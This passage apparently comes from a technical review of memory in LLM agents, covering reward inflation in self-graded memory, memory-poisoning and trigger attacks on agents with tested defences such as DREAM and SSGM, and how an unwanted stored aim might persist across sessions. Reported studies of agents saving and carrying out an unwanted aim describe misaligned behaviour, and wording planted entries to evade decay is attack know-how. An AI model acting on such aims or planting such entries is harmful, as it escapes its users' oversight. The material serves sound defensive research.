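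A wrong note can be recalled more often than a correct one. If an agent has stored the wrong port number for a server and looks it up again after every failed connection, three failures add three recalls that the right number would not have received. An outcome-based rule like MemRL's would lower the note's value, but only if the software receives a low reward for the failure.

### Agents copy what they recall

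Reinforcing bad memories would do little harm if models ignored them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested whether models do so, using three agents. One writes code to answer questions about patient records, one plans paths for a self-driving car, and one identifies network attacks from traffic data. Each agent searches a store of past tasks for the most similar ones (one to four, depending on the agent) and reads their solutions as examples.

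The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's solution resembled the retrieved solution. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. They plot it as curves of running averages and report no correlation coefficient. The curves alone are weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar correct solutions anyway.

A second, more convincing experiment reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples, but replaced the agent's own past solutions with correct ones. Performance changed at once, so the quality of the recalled text clearly affected the new solutions. When the agent stored everything it produced, or everything a language model approved, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on. The agent was copying errors and saving the copies, which it then retrieved in later tasks. This write-back process does not require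 a bonus for recall.

What the agents stored made a large difference:

| What the agent adds to its store | Patient records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every solution | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions that an automatic check accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that agree with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

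The last row stands in for a careful human reviewer. For two of the three agents, storing every solution was clearly worse than storing nothing.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a simple form of survival feedback. Every 200 or 300 tasks, the software deleted records that searches had returned no more than once in that period (or not at all, for the patient-records agent). This removed 60% to 85% of the records and changed performance by at most 1.5 points in six comparisons. Performance with the loosely checked stores stayed as low as before, presumably because the agents kept retrieving the errors that did the damage. The experiment didn't compare this rule with deleting the same number of records at random or by age, so it's unclear whether retrieval counts picked the right ones.

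Another rule deleted records that had often led to poor results. When poor results were identified using the known answers, performance rose for all three agents, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. When they were identified using the automatic check, performance rose by 0.7 points for one agent and fell by 3.0 and 7.6 points for the others. So a rule that uses outcomes can do more harm than one that only counts retrievals if the outcomes are judged inaccurately enough.

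The researchers also combined the two rules. Their formula deletes only records that fail both tests, but the combination left fewer records than either rule alone, so the software must have deleted records that failed either test. When known answers served as the judge, the patient-records agent reached 42.9% with 248 records, compared with 38.9% with about 1,000 records and no deletion.

### Wrong memories with good grades

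Outside a benchmark, an agent rarely has the correct answer and often grades its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* describes how, even without an attacker, wrong solutions then get grades that are too high, and the most overrated ones have the most influence on later tasks. The paper calls this the Echo Gap.

The paper distinguishes two routes. If grades affect ranking, inflated grades bring wrong memories up more often. Let the chance of retrieving a memory with grade Q be proportional to e^(Q/T), where T sets how much randomness there is. Raising the grade of wrong memories from 0 to b then multiplies their share of retrievals by at most

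$$e^{\,b/T}$$

In a store with 90 correct memories graded 1 and 10 wrong ones, with T at 0.5, the wrong memories get 1.5% of retrievals if the agent correctly grades them 0, and 6.9% if it grades them 0.8. Even when the search ignores grades, a model that sees the grade next to each memory may rely more heavily on a wrong solution with a high grade.

On BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries, an agent answered 52.4% correctly without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory, so even memories with inflated grades helped somewhat. Correcting the grades raised the figure to 56.9%. The correction needs a signal whose errors differ from the agent's, such as the result of running a program. Stronger language models didn't provide one in these experiments, because their errors still correlated with the original grader's. A recall count can't provide one either, because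 it involves no judgment of the solution.

### Planted entries and repair by forgetting

A planted entry has no effect until the agent recalls it, and whether the agent does so depends heavily on the query. In one test in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a language model that chose which memories to retrieve picked planted entries for 90–95% of queries close to their purpose and for 3–19% of distant ones. Plain top-k search was less selective, since it has to return k memories even when none fits well. A large store gives a little protection. *MemPoison* (2026) found that adding records to Mem0 and MemGPT diluted planted and useful memories alike, but corruption was still substantial at 500 records.

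*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* uses decay as a defence. In rounds between tasks, its system, DREAM, adjusts the weight w by which it multiplies each memory's similarity. In each round, the software adds a little random noise to every embedding and measures how stable the memory is. Memories that score well below average gain suspicion, s. The software also keeps a trust value c, which follows the success of the tasks for which the agent retrieved the memory. A stable memory with c above 0.5 recovers part of its lost weight. Every other memory decays:

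$$w \leftarrow w\,e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\,(1+k\,s)\,(1-c)$$

With the settings for a patient-records agent (λ₀ = 0.4, k = 10), a memory with full suspicion and no trust loses 99% of its weight in one round. One with neither suspicion nor trust loses 33%. A trusted memory's weight moves 60% of the way to 1.

Recall therefore raises a memory's weight in DREAM only if the task also succeeds. But if the software records a harmful action as a success, the planted memory gains trust, and at c = 1 it stops decaying however suspicious it looks. The published rule also splits one unit of credit among the memories retrieved for a task, so four equally ranked memories get at most 0.25 each. Their trust would settle at or below 0.25, under the 0.5 they need to recover, so useful memories would decay too. The paper's plots show harmless memories staying near full weight, so in practice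 the trust value must start high or most of the credit must go to one memory.

The paper tests two kinds of attack. In one, the planted entry responds to a particular trigger. In the other, it enters the store through ordinary-looking requests. These are results with GPT-5.4-mini:

| Attack and task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
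| Trigger, patient records | 100% | 2.1% | 70.8% | 85.0% |
| Trigger, general questions | 60.0% | 0% | 26.2% | 61.2% |
| Ordinary requests, patient records | 90.7% | 1.6% | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary requests, general questions | 90.8% | 12.0% | 28.5% | 58.4% |

These are large effects, although in the last case a language model that audited the retrieved memories stopped every attack. It's less clear how much forgetting contributed. With λ₀ at 0, so that nothing decays, the trigger attack on the patient-records agent succeeded every time, which suggests that decay was essential there. But on general questions, every attack failed at the same setting. The patient-records results also vary erratically with λ₀. The attack almost always failed at 0.6 and 0.9 but succeeded 99% of the time at 0.7 and 0.8. The formula doesn't explain this variation, and the paper gives no error bars.

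### SSGM: a proposal without a test

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, tie decay directly to recall. Their framework, Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), gives each memory a freshness of

$$w = e^{-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^{\kappa}}$$

where Δτ is the time since its last successful retrieval, η sets the time scale and κ the shape of the curve. The search first finds the top k memories by meaning and then drops those whose freshness is below a threshold. If η were 30 days, κ were 2 and the threshold were 0.1, a memory could go 46 days without a successful retrieval. Each retrieval restores the full 46 days and no more, since there is no strength that accumulates. As in the Digital Life Project, a memory that drops below the threshold can't come back.

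Lam and colleagues don't define "successful", and the rule's effect depends on what it means. If it means that the search returned the memory, a false entry stays fresh as easily as a true one. If it means that the memory led to a good result, the rule resembles MemRL's.

SSGM handles truth and origin separately from decay. One check rejects new memories that contradict a set of core facts, another requires proof of where a memory came from, and a third compares memories with an unchangeable log of raw observations. These seem like the right checks, but the published retrieval formula includes only access rights and freshness, not proof of origin. The first check could also protect an error, because if a core fact is wrong, the software will reject the correction. Lam and colleagues describe a related danger, using the example of a user who changes address.

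The SSGM paper presents a conceptual framework and reports no experiments. It lists three hypotheses for others to test, about gradual distortion, leaks between users and added delay. Testing these would not show whether refreshing memories on retrieval helps false or planted ones persist.

### Could a standing aim keep itself in memory?

Suppose a coding agent has stored a note that it should move a project to a new database. When the note is in its context window, the agent looks for chances to make the move and searches its memory for anything about database migration. These searches retrieve the note, and each retrieval resets the time since its last recall or raises its recall count. This keeps the note available in later sessions, even if the user dropped the plan weeks ago. The same would happen with a goal that nobody wanted in the first place.

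There is good evidence that agents act on stored aims. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to give a model an unwanted aim in a session where it could not act on it. A second session began with an ordinary prompt, an unrelated task and the memory from the first. In 58% of runs across 11 models, the agent saved the aim in the first session and carried it out in the second. This happened in 18% of runs when the first prompt described only what the agent cared about, without stating the aim. Some aims survived 100 sessions of unrelated work.

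However, the software in these experiments loaded the whole memory into every session, with no search or decay, so recall had nothing to reinforce. *MemoryDojo* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a planted instruction from the first session was still visible to the model before the twentieth because it was stored in Letta's always-visible memory. An aim can evidently last without feedback from recall if the system keeps it visible to the model.

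The next step, from the aim to the agent's searches, has the least support. Xiong and colleagues showed that agents copy retrieved solutions, but they didn't study what the agents search for. The agents in *Generative Agents* make plans from recalled memories, but nobody measured how this planning changes later retrieval. The step from a matching search back to the note has better support, because *Hidden in Memory* reports a retrieval rate of 90–95%.

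Under the published rules, recall then preserves the note, and the effect can be large. Under MemoryBank's rule, with the deletion threshold assumed earlier, a memory recalled every two weeks almost always disappears, while one recalled daily usually lasts. If acting on the note led the agent to recall it daily instead of every two weeks, the extra recalls would probably save it from deletion.

But there is a gap between sessions. When a new session starts, a note that the agent has to search for isn't in the context window, so it can't influence the first search. The user's new task does that. The loop needs something to carry it across, such as a saved plan, an unfinished file, or ordinary work that happens to match the note. Let m be the average number of later sessions in which a matching search occurs because the agent acted on the note in one session, and let p be the chance that such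 a search finds it. If pm is below 1, one recall prompted by the user's own work leads to an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-pm}$$

recalls in total, including the first. If pm is above 1, the note can keep coming back without any help from the user's work. With p at 0.9, m has to be more than about 1.1. With p at 0.1 it has to be more than 10. There seem to be no measurements of m. It could well be small, and each reading also gives the model another chance to notice that the note is out of date and delete it.

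No published experiment appears to vary the strength of reinforcement and measure whether a stored aim persists. The closest test, in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, varied how fast trusted memories recover their weight. With no recovery, the trigger attack on the patient-records agent still succeeded only 2.1% of the time, but accuracy was 67.4% instead of 85.0%. However, recovery in that system depends on successful tasks, and the planted entries weren't standing aims. Even the benefit for accuracy is uncertain, because most other recovery rates gave accuracies between 67% and 77%.

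### Rarely needed entries, harmful and protective

Decay based on recall also works against an attacker. Many designs would delete a planted entry that is recalled only on a rare trigger before that trigger occurs. If GitHub Copilot resets its 28-day timer at every use, a planted memory triggered twice a year at random moments would last about 30 days on average, and would usually be deleted before its first use.

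An instruction never to change the production database without a backup might also be needed only twice a year, and it would disappear just as quickly. In DREAM, if trust starts at zero, a memory that raises no suspicion but is never used falls below the archive threshold of 0.1 after six rounds, and a single forgetting step runs ten rounds. Ranking rules can push such a memory far down the results without deleting it, as happened to the allergy record in Mem0's test. The attacker may even have the advantage, because he can word an entry to match the agent's everyday queries, while a safety instruction has to be about the rare situation it covers.

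No one seems to have measured how often decay buries safety instructions. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *FSFM*, using records from a China Mobile customer-service assistant and keeping only 70% of them. Their rule scores each record for quality, business value, and recency and use, and subtracts points for dangerous content. With their weights, recency and use can add at most 0.4 points, while a "dangerous" label subtracts 1.

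The rule removed all of the dangerous records, but Gu and colleagues had taken these from a public collection of harmful texts and labelled them beforehand. The test therefore shows that penalising labelled records works, but not that harmful records can be identified by disuse. Although the rule's score is supposed to favour important records, it deleted about 30% of the records classed as important and less than 1% of the generic ones.

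Keeping safety instructions in an always-visible block avoids the problem, but it also protects anything else in the block, including a planted instruction like the one in *MemoryDojo*.
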